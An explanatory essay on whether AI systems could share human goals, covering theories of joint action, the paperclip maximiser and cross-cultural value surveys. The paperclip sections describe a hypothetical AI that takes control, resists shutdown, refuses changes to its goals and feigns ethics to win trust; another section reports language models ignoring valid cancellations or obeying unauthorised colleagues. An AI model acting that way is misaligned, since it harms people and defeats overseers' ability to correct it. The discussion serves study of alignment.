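# Whether AI systems very different from humans could share human goals, and whether a machine collective could be one with humanity

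## What it means to share a goal with another kind of mind

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can plan and carry out long tasks without a human body, a childhood or an evolutionary past. Whether such a system could want what people want is an open question, as is the larger question of whether many of them acting together could count as part of humanity or would be a separate power alongside it. Philosophers have long asked similar questions about animals, companies and imagined aliens. These questions now matter in practice because people hand over more and more decisions to machines.

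In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) describe three trends that make it more important for AI systems to share human goals. People are delegating to AI systems more often, in matters where mistakes do more harm, and for work they cannot easily check. A competent system that shares its operator's goals can do such work alone. A system that only seems to share them may do equally well for years, until a situation arises in which the difference matters. It is therefore important to specify what "share" means, since people use the word for at least five different relations.

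### The basic terms

Korinek and Balwit define an agent as anything that it is useful to describe as pursuing goals. A driver who sees a woman walking towards a crosswalk does better to guess that she wants to cross than to work out where her leg movements will take her. The same shortcut works for companies, governments and many AI systems, but rarely for a rock. A robot is an agent while it operates, but not when someone recycles it for scrap metal.

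This is a thin definition of an agent. As IVADO (2026), a Canadian AI research consortium, points out, philosophy typically treats agents as members of moral and political communities, while AI researchers use the term without assuming any inner life or moral responsibility. Public discussion mixes the two uses. The thin sense is better for asking about strange minds because it leaves open whether they belong to any community.

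A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach another goal. Two agents can agree on every instrumental goal and on no final one. A famine charity and a gambler, for example, both want money, but for different ends. An agent's values are the lasting preferences, including moral ones, by which it ranks its options.

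A utility function represents such a ranking by giving each outcome X a number u(X), so that u(X) is greater than u(Y) exactly when the agent prefers X to Y. Not every ranking fits this form. Korinek and Balwit mention lexicographic preferences, as in an agent who would not accept the slightest loss of honesty for any sum of money and considers money only when choosing between equally honest options. They also note that people juggle several competing goals whose weights shift over time, so human behaviour may not fit any utility function. Comparing a person with a machine by their utility functions therefore assumes that the person has one.

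Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what humans want or ought to want, but this leaves open which humans. Korinek and Balwit call a system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, including everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a man builds a recommendation system that succeeds in keeping users engaged on a social network but also makes politics more polarised, and he doesn't change it. The system is very well aligned with his goals but is not socially aligned.

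### Five senses of sharing

In the simplest sense, two minds share a goal when they want the same outcome. A doctor and a diagnostic program both rank "the patient recovers" above "the patient dies", regardless of who gets the credit. If they rank all outcomes the same way, they can still disagree about facts and methods, but not about which outcomes are better.

Agents can also have the same kind of self-directed goal, meaning a goal that refers to its holder. Every runner in a race wants "that I win". The runners understand what each other wants, but at most one of them can get it.

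Much of ordinary life depends on goals that people only partly share. An angling club and a bird sanctuary both want a clean river, but the club wants the fish for its members and the sanctuary wants them for the birds. How useful such an overlap is depends on whether the two sides ever have to settle the part they disagree about.

An agent can also want another's goals to succeed. A father with no interest in chess hopes his daughter wins her tournament because she wants to win it. Direct alignment often aims at something like this, a system that cares about a task only because its operator wants it done. The relation can be one-way, but at least one agent must want something independently, because two agents who each wanted only that the other get its way would have nothing to do.

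Finally, agents can hold a joint goal, which they pursue together as theirs. *Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert, 2009) illustrates the difference with an example. Ben, gesturing towards Celia, says that they are going shopping. If someone replied that Ben intends to go shopping and Celia intends to go shopping, Ben would be right to be irritated, because two separate intentions with the same content are not what he meant by "we".

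Confusing these relations leads to mistakes, and survival is the clearest case. Suppose two agents, A and B, depend on a power supply that can keep only one of them running. Each has a single final goal, which it would describe as "my own survival". The descriptions match, but A wants A to survive and B wants B to survive, so neither can achieve its goal unless the other fails.

Small changes to the goal can change the result. B would hand over the power supply if both agents wanted "that A survive", and they could toss a coin if both wanted "that at least one of us survive". A second power supply would also end the conflict, but this is less reassuring because their goals would stay the same. Each agent would plug itself in and leave the other alone, just as two agents who wished each other well would. Korinek and Balwit treat goals and actions as two descriptions that translate into each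 other within a given environment. Here, an observer can't infer the goals from the actions while power is plentiful, and has to wait for a shortage or create one.

Like "my survival", the phrase "human values" refers to different things depending on who is speaking and where they stand in history. If octopuses had developed language and computers first, their engineers would now be worrying about how to give machines octopus values. An AI system with the goal "that my own kind flourish" could share that goal word for word with many humans and still be their rival, because "my own kind" would refer to AI systems. People presumably want a system that cares about what humans mean by "human values", even though the system is not human.

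### What a joint goal asks of a partner

Philosophers have two well-developed accounts of joint goals, which have rather different requirements. Bratman's *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (2022) explains joint action through individuals' ordinary plans. On this account, if two people share an intention to travel to Boston together, each intends that the two of them make the trip, partly through the other's own intention, which rules out throwing the other into the trunk of the car. Their detailed plans are compatible, and each adjusts to what the other does. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

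Bratman does not require the two to have the same reasons for going or to owe each other anything. He imagines a string quartet of Ayn Rand readers who insist that they have no obligations to one another. They can still play together beautifully because their plans interlock.

Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, thinks that this leaves out the most important part. In her example, Marta and José are walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta, unlike a bystander, is in a position to demand an explanation and rebuke him. If he wants to go home, he should get her agreement first. Gilbert explains both facts by joint commitment, which the parties make by openly expressing their readiness to commit. This binds them, as a unit, to act as a single holder of the goal would act. Neither can cancel the commitment alone, and each has standing (an authority that comes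 from having helped to make it) to hold the other to it.

An obvious worry about Bratman's version is that people can change an intention whenever they like, so a partner who finds something better to do may simply leave. Gilbert's version addresses this worry by adding joint commitment, which goes beyond the psychology of individuals. *Intuitions about joint commitment* reports experiments that used controlled scenarios to test whether people without philosophical training see such commitment as part of acting together. Their answers hinted at some link between commitment and joint action but did not support the view that commitment is essential to it. The same study warns that intuitions may be a poor basis for theories of joint action, which is a problem for both sides. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together* (2022), Bratman suggests that he and Gilbert have slightly different projects,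 since she wants the idea behind everyday talk and he wants a set of conditions that is enough for acting together.

That last point makes it easier for a non-human to qualify as a partner. Because Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient, he leaves room for other mechanisms that serve the same function, and he allows the more complicated intentions to be implicit in a partner's dispositions. A partner must hold a plan over time, fill in the details, fit them to someone else's and notice when the other party drops out, but it needs no human body or feelings. *Acting with AI* (2026), a study of liability law, uses an earlier version of Bratman's conditions to identify where work with AI agents falls short, and concludes that such agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. That may well be true of many present systems, but it does not follow from Bratman's theory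 alone, and whether a given system meets his conditions is partly an empirical question.

On Gilbert's account, by contrast, a partner has to understand who can release whom from a commitment. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, examined something close to this in six language models, which are AI systems that produce text. In their simulated office chat, an assistant promises one team member to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. Someone then cancels the promise. Only the person who received it, or someone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy, has the right to do so.

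The models both dropped promises they should have kept and carried out promises that had been cancelled. With no stated policy, two of the larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, dropped the promise when a mere colleague directly told them to, in 89% and 83% of runs. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out the task in 69% of runs after the right person had cancelled it, typically acknowledging the cancellation and then doing the task anyway a few turns later. Another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, failed to carry out promises that nobody had cancelled in 64% of runs. Failures like these count against the models on Bratman's conditions as much as on Gilbert's, because a partner who loses track of the plan cannot do its part in a shared one.

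But the failures look repairable. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel a promise raised gpt-6.1-sol from 50% to 81% on the strictest measure of correct behaviour. When the models kept a written ledger of commitments, four of five stopped taking unwanted actions after a valid release. Wei and colleagues studied promises that a machine owes to a person, which are simpler than Gilbert's joint commitments. In a joint commitment, each party has the standing to rebuke the other, so the machine could rebuke a human who walks off. Keeping good track of promises is some evidence that a machine can track standing, but much weaker evidence that it has any itself.

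Neither philosopher requires the parties to agree on final goals, and Gilbert says so explicitly. Marta and José can be walking to the bank together even if she privately plans to start a quarrel halfway there and he plans to complain about his knee. So a machine with thoroughly alien final goals could still hold a joint goal with a person, but people could infer little from that joint goal about what the machine would do once the commitment ended. The theory makes it easy to extend cooperation to other kinds of minds, but it offers little reassurance to anyone worried about AI systems that cooperate only for as long as it suits them.

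### Reading goals in a strange mind

All of this assumes that people can tell what a strange mind wants. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett gave the best-known explanations of how people could do this.

Davidson (1974) argues in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* that understanding a speaker's words is closely tied to working out what the speaker believes and wants. Imagine a stranger who makes a certain sound whenever rain begins. To guess that the sound means "it is raining", a listener has to assume that the stranger has noticed the rain and believes that it is falling. If the stranger might be wrong about everything, the listener would have no way to tell what the sound means. Under Davidson's principle of charity, an interpreter therefore has to start by assuming that most of what the speaker believes is true. The interpreter can identify differences only against this background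 of agreement.

To consider whether some minds could be too alien for this, Davidson imagines that English speakers can translate Saturnian and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but no English speaker can translate Plutonian directly. He asks how anyone would know that the Saturnian was translating at all. The English speaker has only a translation of the Saturnian's own report, which might be wrong.

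Dennett (1971) offers a way to attribute goals that does not require language. *Intentional Systems* describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. The first is to trace its physics, which is hopeless in practice. The second is to follow its program, but the programs of the best machines of the day were already too complex for this. The third, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, is to ascribe some information and goals to the machine, work out the most rational move, and expect that move. The calculation is the same whether or not the machine "really" has beliefs. Dennett then extends the method to creatures on a distant planet, however unlike humans they are. If natural selection shaped them, an observer can identify what threatens and sustains them, infer what they would want, and predict what they will do.

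Even a thermostat can be said to want the room at 65 degrees and to think that closing a switch will get it there. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, contrasts this with an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different cues. The animal's goal connects behaviours that a purely mechanical description would leave unrelated. It seems right to require the same of goals attributed to AI systems, because a goal that accounts for only one habit explains very little.

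An AI system that people understand easily need not share much of what they care about. A chess computer's opponent reads it accurately and agrees with it about the rules and the position of every piece, but wants it to lose. The principle of charity therefore supports the inference that a mind we can interpret is like us in its beliefs, but not that it shares our final goals.

Charity may have to cover desires as well, as a defender of Davidson might reply, because we could not interpret a creature whose wants made no sense to us. But we can make sense of wants we do not share, and the wants we can attribute through interpretation give little support for shared goals. Dennett says that we carry over to his alien planet only the categories of rationality, perception and action, with no peculiarly human inclinations or pleasures. He says we can expect the creatures to accept the truths of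 logic, and that we cannot suppose they normally desire their own destruction. *The Space Of Possible Minds*, by the biologist Michael Levin, lists more features common to all active agents, including vulnerability to damage, limited perspectives and a desire to understand the world. Most of these are either not goals at all or self-directed goals, like the desire "that I not be destroyed" that A and B had in common.

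Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, doubts that even this much understanding will lead to agreement. He argues that advanced AI agents will have senses, internal states and possibilities for action very different from ours, and so will typically lack a common framework for agreeing with people on values, just as other animals do. If this means that we could make no sense of such agents, it conflicts with Davidson's argument. The animal comparison suggests a milder and more plausible reading, that we could understand such agents to some extent without being able to agree with them on values. We can tell that a dog is hungry, for example, without being able to agree with it on a fair way to divide the food.

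### Three meanings of "one with humanity"

Talk of machines becoming one with humanity mixes three ideas. The most literal is that humans and machines would form one group agent, meaning a group that acts on its own beliefs and goals, which can differ from those of its members. For example, a company may pursue a merger that most of its staff dislike. Philosophers disagree about what makes a group an agent, and some doubt that acting together ever creates an additional one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a view that people who act together always form a group that literally has intentions, and notes that John Searle refuses to accept so many group minds. If Searle is right, a human and a machine could share any number of joint goals without becoming one agent. Likewise, a machine collective, meaning many AI systems or copies that coordinate their actions,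 may not be a group agent.

Another idea is that humans and machines would belong to one moral community, whose members owe one another consideration and, where able, can hold one another to account. This doesn't require them to merge. The remaining idea is that machines would share a lineage or kind with humanity because they descend from it or resemble it in the right way, though theories of what "we" are disagree about what the right way is.

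Individuals can belong to one kind, and even to one moral community, without forming one agent. Soldiers in opposing armies are an example, since they are all human and most views place them in the same moral community. Levin describes cancer cells as cells that disconnect from the body's signalling networks and begin to treat the rest of the body as mere surroundings. They do this despite having the same ancestry as every other cell in the patient.

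Levin's essay covers all three ideas. He describes bodies as wholes with goals that their parts cannot conceive of, asks how very different beings that deserve moral consideration can care for one another, compares AI systems to children, and hopes that people will learn to "recognize kin in novel embodiments". He says he is not arguing that current AI designs have anything like a human mind. Each idea may be defensible, but an argument for one is not an argument for the next. Kinship with AI systems would not show that they wish people well, nor would a duty to treat them decently make them part of a common agent with humanity.

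Anyone who claims that an artificial mind shares human goals, or that a collective of such minds is one with humanity, can therefore expect to be asked which sense of sharing they mean. They can also expect to be asked what evidence they have, beyond the machine's familiar words or its familiar behaviour in easy conditions, and what would break the sharing. Possible causes include a shortage, a gain in power, the end of a commitment, or just a change in who is saying "we".

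## The paperclip maximiser, the standard case against shared goals

The best-known argument that a capable machine might share no human goals is a thought experiment about paperclips. An AI system has the single final goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and it is far better than people at science, planning and persuasion. It has no hostility towards people, but their bodies and cities contain matter it can use, and they might try to switch it off. It therefore takes control and turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories (Bostrom, 2003, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

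The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had mentioned such a machine a few months earlier, in March 2003, on a mailing list for futurists. It is unclear who thought of it first, since Bostrom must have written his paper some time before it appeared. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine pursues exactly the goal they built into it. According to Multicore, Dixon-Luinenburg and Raemon, in *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case where humans aim at one goal but the system's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to them, such as a preference for a tiny molecular shape.

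Researchers call Bostrom's case a failure of outer alignment (people chose the wrong goal) and Yudkowsky's a failure of inner alignment (the system acquired a different goal from the one people chose). More careful instructions would help with the first but might not help with the second.

### What the maximiser wants

In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the machine's utility function as the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Suppose one plan yields 1,000 lasting paperclips and spares a town, while another yields 1,001 and destroys it. The machine picks the second plan because its utility function counts only paperclips. It only has to consistently choose whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips, even if its foresight is imperfect.

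The machine would still share many instrumental goals with people. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this instrumental convergence: agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, because those are useful for almost anything. The maximiser would seek energy, raw materials and an accurate understanding of physics, and it would try to stay in existence for as long as that helped to produce paperclips. Sharing these goals would not make it a friend, because it would compete with people for resources, such as iron ore, that both need for different purposes.

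A paperclip maximiser would cooperate much better with its own copies than with people. Its goal is more paperclips, not its own survival, so if two maximisers had only enough electricity to run one, the less productive one would switch itself off. Bostrom suggests that when software agents can copy themselves and swap memories, it may sometimes make more sense to tell them apart by their final values than by their bodies. A million paperclip maximisers could be as united as any machine collective, but people would not be part of it.

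A paperclip maximiser that considered rewriting itself to care about people would judge the change by its current goal, predict fewer paperclips and refuse. An agent with good goals would keep them for the same reason. Bostrom points out that a friend who would willingly become someone who wants to hurt you is not much of a friend. He limits the argument to agents with a clearly identifiable top goal, which people may not have.

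There are exceptions even then. Bostrom notes that if an agent might miss out on valuable deals because nobody trusts it, it could have reason to make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change. A paperclip maximiser could in this way come to value keeping its promises to people as an end in itself, even though it made the change only to get more paperclips. This could happen only if it needed those people's cooperation and they could inspect its goals.

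### The argument behind the example

The story rests on four claims. The first is that possible minds vary far more than human minds do. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different, but their brains would have been nearly identical, and their minds were very similar by the standard of all possible minds. An intelligent alien would differ more from either of them, but it would have evolved, so it might well care about food, injury or its young. An artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

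Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which can be used to count grains of sand as well as to cure disease. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

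The third claim is that human values have many parts, some of which people notice only when they are missing. Yudkowsky imagines a powerful mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. A mind that lacked only the human concern for conscious experience might fill the universe with brilliant discoveries and leave no conscious being to enjoy them.

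Critics are partly right that a capable agent would seek out novelty anyway, because new information is useful. But an agent that explores only for this reason will stop when new information is no longer useful to it, whereas people keep wanting new music long after they have enough to fill a lifetime.

The last claim is that a powerful agent will sacrifice anything its goal leaves out whenever doing so even slightly advances that goal. Multicore and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose only goal is to eliminate cancer, which it could achieve by vaporising every human. Together, the third and fourth claims imply the fragility of value, the thesis that strong optimisation for slightly wrong values produces a world nearly worthless to humans.

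### How much does one missing value cost?

A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that human value depends on three goods, say company, discovery and comfort, in amounts x, y and z, and that there are 90 units of resources to divide among them. The score is the geometric mean of the three amounts:

V = (x × y × z)^(1/3)

An even split gives 30 units to each good and scores 30, the highest possible score. An agent that cares about only the first two goods will spend 45 units on each and nothing on the third, so it scores 0 even though it has two of the three human values exactly right.

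If the agent instead gives the third good 1% of its concern, it maximises x^0.495 × y^0.495 × z^0.01. An agent maximising this kind of formula splits its budget in proportion to the weights, so the third good gets 0.9 units and the human score rises to about 12. The table shows more cases.

| Agent in charge | Units for each good | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Values all three goods equally | 30, 30, 30 | 30 |
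| Gives the third good 10% of the weight | 40.5, 40.5, 9 | 24.5 |
| Gives the third good 1% of the weight | 44.55, 44.55, 0.9 | 12.1 |
| Ignores the third good | 45, 45, 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the third good, but people protect 5 units of it | 42.5, 42.5, 5 | 20.8 |
| Ignores the third good and controls only 9 units; people split the other 81 evenly | 31.5, 31.5, 27 | 29.9 |

An agent with badly incomplete values does almost no harm if it controls a tenth of the resources, but ruins everything if it controls all of them. The harm therefore depends on the agent's power as well as its values, which is consistent with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reply that a safe AI system does not need exactly the right values.

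The zero comes from the choice to multiply the goods, which makes each of them indispensable. If human value were the average of the three amounts, every possible division would score 30, and an agent could ignore comfort entirely without lowering the score. Real human values are probably a mixture of the two. A life with plenty of company and little comfort can still be good, but it is much harder to see what would be good about a universe with no conscious beings. The argument is therefore stronger for some missing values than for others.

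A 1% weight is enough to make this agent spend something on the third good only because the agent also multiplies the goods together. If it added them up as 0.495x + 0.495y + 0.01z, a unit spent on either of the first two goods would always be worth 49.5 times as much to it as a unit spent on the third. It would spend nothing on the third good, and the human score would be 0 again. Caring about people a little is not enough if an AI system would always rather use the next unit of resources for something else.

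Whether 12 out of 30 is a disaster depends on what it is compared with. With 9,000 units, the agent with the 1% weight would score about 1,213, some forty times what people could achieve with 90 units and perfect values. Bostrom similarly says that even a tiny share of a superintelligence's benefits might be enough for a very long and very good life. But the best possible score with 9,000 units is 3,000, so about 60% of the value would still be lost. MacAskill is concerned with this sort of loss in *Better Futures* (2025), which argues that a future in which humanity survives could still fall far short of what is possible.

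### Soares on strange minds

One could object that it is parochial to mind if machines fill the galaxy with their own projects rather than human ones. Nate Soares, an AI researcher who works closely with Yudkowsky, partly agrees. He would count it as a win if the future were full of weird artificial minds having fun in ways he could barely understand. But he worries that AI systems will not bring about that future unless people work out how to make them care about it.

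He illustrates this with a parable in which people from Earth meet the drones of an alien ant queen. The drones explain that they would love to kill the visitors and lay eggs in their corpses, but will trade because the visitors are too strong. When the humans ask whether sentient beings don't naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is peculiar to humans.

Soares separates two kinds of human desire. Some are narrow, like his preference for vanilla ice cream, and he doesn't care whether an AI system shares those. Others are inclusive, like the wish that everyone, aliens included, should get whatever they enjoy. This is what he means by cosmopolitan value. It is concerned with others, but it exists in human brains and nothing guarantees that it exists anywhere else, so the ant queen might not return people's good wishes.

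It also doesn't help if a machine's values are rich and complicated. In another of his parables, an AI system kills everyone and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two alike, that have no audience.

Soares has also compared how well the future might go under different kinds of minds, using seven grades that run from "strong utopia" (at least 95% of the potential value) to "strong dystopia". If humans never built superintelligent AI and no aliens interfered, he gives about an 82% chance of reaching one of the top two grades. He thinks a randomly chosen alien species would do much worse, though probably better than an empty universe, and he guesses that more species would resemble strange relatives than squiggle maximisers. He ranks superintelligent AI built with anything like the methods of 2022 last, because he expects it to leave a wasteland, probably with nothing conscious in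 it.

He puts aliens ahead of AI systems because of where their values come from. He thinks human kindness to outsiders came from an unusual mix of circumstances. Our ancestors depended on people beyond their families, could not calculate exactly how much each favour would benefit them, and developed too quickly for natural selection to remove the extra goodwill. Some alien species may have gone through something similar, but training an AI system to be as capable as possible is a very different process.

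Soares describes his numbers as rough and off-the-cuff, and part of the ranking follows from his definitions. He gives humans with aligned superintelligence a 100% chance of utopia, but he defines that scenario as one where they have solved every problem of aiming it at what people would ideally want. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* objects that this result may hold only for very strong definitions of alignment, and that society would still need the capacity and the will to pursue good values. Soares's case for preferring aliens to machines is also uncertain, because we know of only one evolved civilisation. His point about cosmopolitan value is stronger, because it requires only that concern for others be one value among many and that a mind could lack it.

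### Would a clever enough machine see its mistake?

Many people's first reaction to the thought experiment is that anything so intelligent would realise that paperclips are a stupid thing to want. Philosophers have more careful versions of this objection. Moral realists believe there are moral facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks. If so, a better reasoner should be better at finding them, just as it would be better at mathematics. Bostrom accepts this much, saying that if ethics has correct answers that reasoning can reach, a superintelligence could find them more accurately than people can. Realists who expect convergence add that anyone who fully grasps a moral truth will be moved to act on it.

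In the Kantian version, which doesn't rely on independent moral facts, an agent that acts for reasons must regard its ends as worth pursuing. Nothing makes paperclips worth pursuing except that the agent has chosen them, so it must treat rational choice itself as the source of their worth. But people also make rational choices. To be consistent, the agent must respect those choices, and it can't do that while turning people into paperclips.

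The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, like the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, argue against the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon say that the case for AI risk relies on two meanings of "intelligence". Bostrom warns about a superintelligence that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain, and ethical reasoning is one of those domains. But in the orthogonality thesis, he uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at choosing means. Müller and Cannon have a point about the wording, since Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom".

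The usual answer to all these arguments is that knowing a moral truth doesn't necessarily motivate an agent to act on it. David Hume held that beliefs motivate people only when combined with a desire. A paperclip maximiser might write the best book ever written on ethics, use it to win people's trust, and have no desire to follow its conclusions.

The answer does not depend on Hume being right. Bostrom argues that even if moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough standing desire for paperclips could outweigh them. A machine could also be extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs, or be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

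He borrows an example from Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way unless it will happen on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought him irrational, and perhaps he is, but he could still be excellent at planning. The Kantian argument has the same problem. A maximiser only needs to predict which action leads to more paperclips, and it doesn't have to think paperclips are worth anything. A Kantian can say that such a thing isn't really an agent, but it would still be one in Korinek and Balwit's thin sense, and it could still dismantle the planet.

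This answer does not refute one form of the objection. Multicore and colleagues concede in a footnote that some empirical version of moral realism might hold, meaning that the minds people actually build might tend to arrive at decent values even though other minds are possible. Describing a possible exception does not rule this out. Even so, machines that converged on the moral truth would share human goals only to the extent that humans had converged on it too. If that truth demanded great sacrifices, people might not welcome machines that acted on it.

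### From possible to likely

If the answer to the moral realist is right, the paperclip maximiser shows that a mind could be highly capable without sharing any human final goal, so capability alone is no evidence of goodwill. The example does not show how likely such a mind is. In a footnote, Bostrom limits the orthogonality thesis to what is logically possible, and says this does not mean it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, whether arbitrary or respectful of humans.

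Even if human-like minds are a tiny part of the space of possible minds, it doesn't follow that an artificial mind will almost certainly fall outside that part, because engineers don't pick minds at random. Nearly all possible arrangements of ten thousand bricks are useless heaps, yet bricklayers build houses every day. The probability depends on how well developers can give AI the goals they intend, and Yudkowsky's version of the story is about people who aim for one goal and end up with another.

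Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* warns that a claim about all possible AI systems is much more dubious than a claim about at least one. This casts equal doubt on the claims that AI systems will naturally be kind and that they will naturally be hostile. Strange inner workings also do not settle whether an AI system could share a human's goal. *Won't AIs inevitably be cold and logical*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that the computer Deep Blue played world-beating chess without the kinds of thoughts that Garry Kasparov had. Deep Blue was still trying to checkmate its opponent, just as he was.

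Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. If its designers are competent, it will want what they intended. If they copied it from a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, if the copying doesn't corrupt them. Otherwise, an observer can at least expect it to have the instrumental goals that nearly every agent has, but can infer little about its final goals from them.

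He also says that an AI system with a simple goal, like counting sand grains, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. This seems right if programmers write the goal into the system as a formula. It is much less obvious if the system acquires its goals through training, because a goal that takes one line to state may be no easier to instil than a complicated one.

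## Human disagreement as a test of how much sharing is needed

Two neighbours can disagree about religion, abortion, money and how strictly to bring up a child, yet nobody thinks that either of them lacks human goals. If people can differ this deeply and still share human goals, then an AI system's differences from people aren't enough to show that it lacks those goals.

The argument is sound but weak. It removes one bad reason for excluding AI systems, but it does not show that any AI system qualifies. Going further requires knowing how much people differ and what they still have in common. Psychologists and anthropologists have tried to measure both.

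### What people agree on

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, used survey data from 63 countries. Respondents rated more than fifty values, such as honesty, wealth and social justice, as guiding principles in their lives, on a scale from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). Schwartz and Bardi grouped these values into ten types. They began with 13 samples that roughly represented a national or local population, then checked the results against about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 countries and about 19,000 students in 54.

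Benevolence, which covers helpfulness, honesty and loyalty among people close to one another, came first on average in all three sets of samples, and power came last. Independence of thought and action ranked near the top, as did universalism, which extends concern to outsiders. Schwartz and Bardi correlated each country's ratings with the average of the other countries. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the 13 broader samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students, where 1 would be a perfect match.

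African countries were the main exception. Their student samples had a mean correlation of only 0.73 with the worldwide pattern but 0.94 with one another, and all the black African samples ranked conformity highest. Answers from a few of these samples were unreliable, but the high agreement within the region suggests that the different ranking is real. Some of the 13 broader samples still covered only a narrow group. The Chinese sample consisted of 208 factory workers in Shanghai, and the South African sample consisted of employed white people in a single town.

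A country where half the people revere tradition and half despise it could have the same average as one where everybody is lukewarm. Because averages can hide such differences, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) compared whole distributions of answers in *A New Way to Look at the Data*. They used the sixth round of the World Values Survey, with 86,272 respondents in 60 countries, and estimated how much any two groups overlap on 22 measures of values, trust and moral attitudes.

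If two groups' answers form bell curves of the same width, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, the overlap is

2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Even a gap that psychologists call large, d = 0.8, leaves an overlap of 69%. The average overlap between countries was 84%, compared with 97% between men and women.

Some countries differ far more than the average suggests. On sexual morality, including the acceptability of homosexuality and abortion, the least similar pair of countries overlapped by only 6%. The median answer in Pakistan was 1.14 on a ten-point scale, close to "never justifiable", while in the Netherlands and Sweden it was 7.14.

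Two countries can also be very similar on every question and still quite different overall. The average gap between countries was 0.39 standard deviations. If two countries differed by this much on each of 22 unrelated measures, the combined distance would be 0.39 × √22, or about 1.83, and the overlap would fall to about 36%. Real attitudes are correlated, so the true figure would be different.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies to look for moral agreement between them. Their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting property.

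They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and social norms. In 962 cases, a paragraph showed approval or disapproval of one of these behaviours, and in 961 of those it was approval. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, among whom openly stealing from others could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of them. But seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk showed approval of respecting property.

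This is good evidence against the view that some societies consider loyalty or courage bad, but weaker evidence that every society values all seven behaviours. The researchers found evidence for an average of only 4.4 of them per society, and found approval of fair division in just nine societies. Curry and colleagues point out that missing evidence may only mean that no anthropologist wrote about the matter. Their coding rules were also generous, since they counted a mention of "family loyalty" as approval of it.

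In a comment printed with Curry and colleagues' article, the psychologist Paul Bloom mentions utilitarian friends who think family ties have no special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference to superiors. He adds that people everywhere moralise about sex and the treatment of the dead, which have little obvious connection with cooperation. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a 2021 review, also objects that the theory neglects disgust. The seven behaviours look like a common core of morality that leaves out some of what people argue about most.

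### Where the agreement runs out

People agree much more about which things are good than about which should take priority when they conflict. Nearly everyone will say that loyalty to one's family is good and that theft is bad, but people will disagree about whether a man should report his brother for stealing.

Curry and colleagues could record only whether a society approved of a behaviour, not how strongly, but they had the impression that societies ranked the same values differently. Societies seemed to differ on whether family came before the wider group, and on whether the duty to take revenge outweighed group harmony.

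People can also agree on a value and its importance but disagree about what it requires. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked whether countries differ more in which behaviours people think express a value than in how important people think the value is. Among 630 students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom, they found several meaningful differences between countries in the behaviours given as examples. Earlier research had found that how important people rate values varies much more within countries than between them.

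In the Moral Machine experiment (2018), visitors to a website made about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. Around the world, they tended to spare humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. But countries fell into three broad clusters, and the preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in the mainly Asian cluster. The visitors chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of their countries, and real drivers almost never face such a choice.

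Contact between countries has not removed these differences. *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024) reports that values in 76 countries, measured on 40 survey items, grew further apart between 1981 and 2022. They diverged most on tolerance and openness, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Neighbouring countries meanwhile became more alike, so the world may be dividing into regions with similar values.

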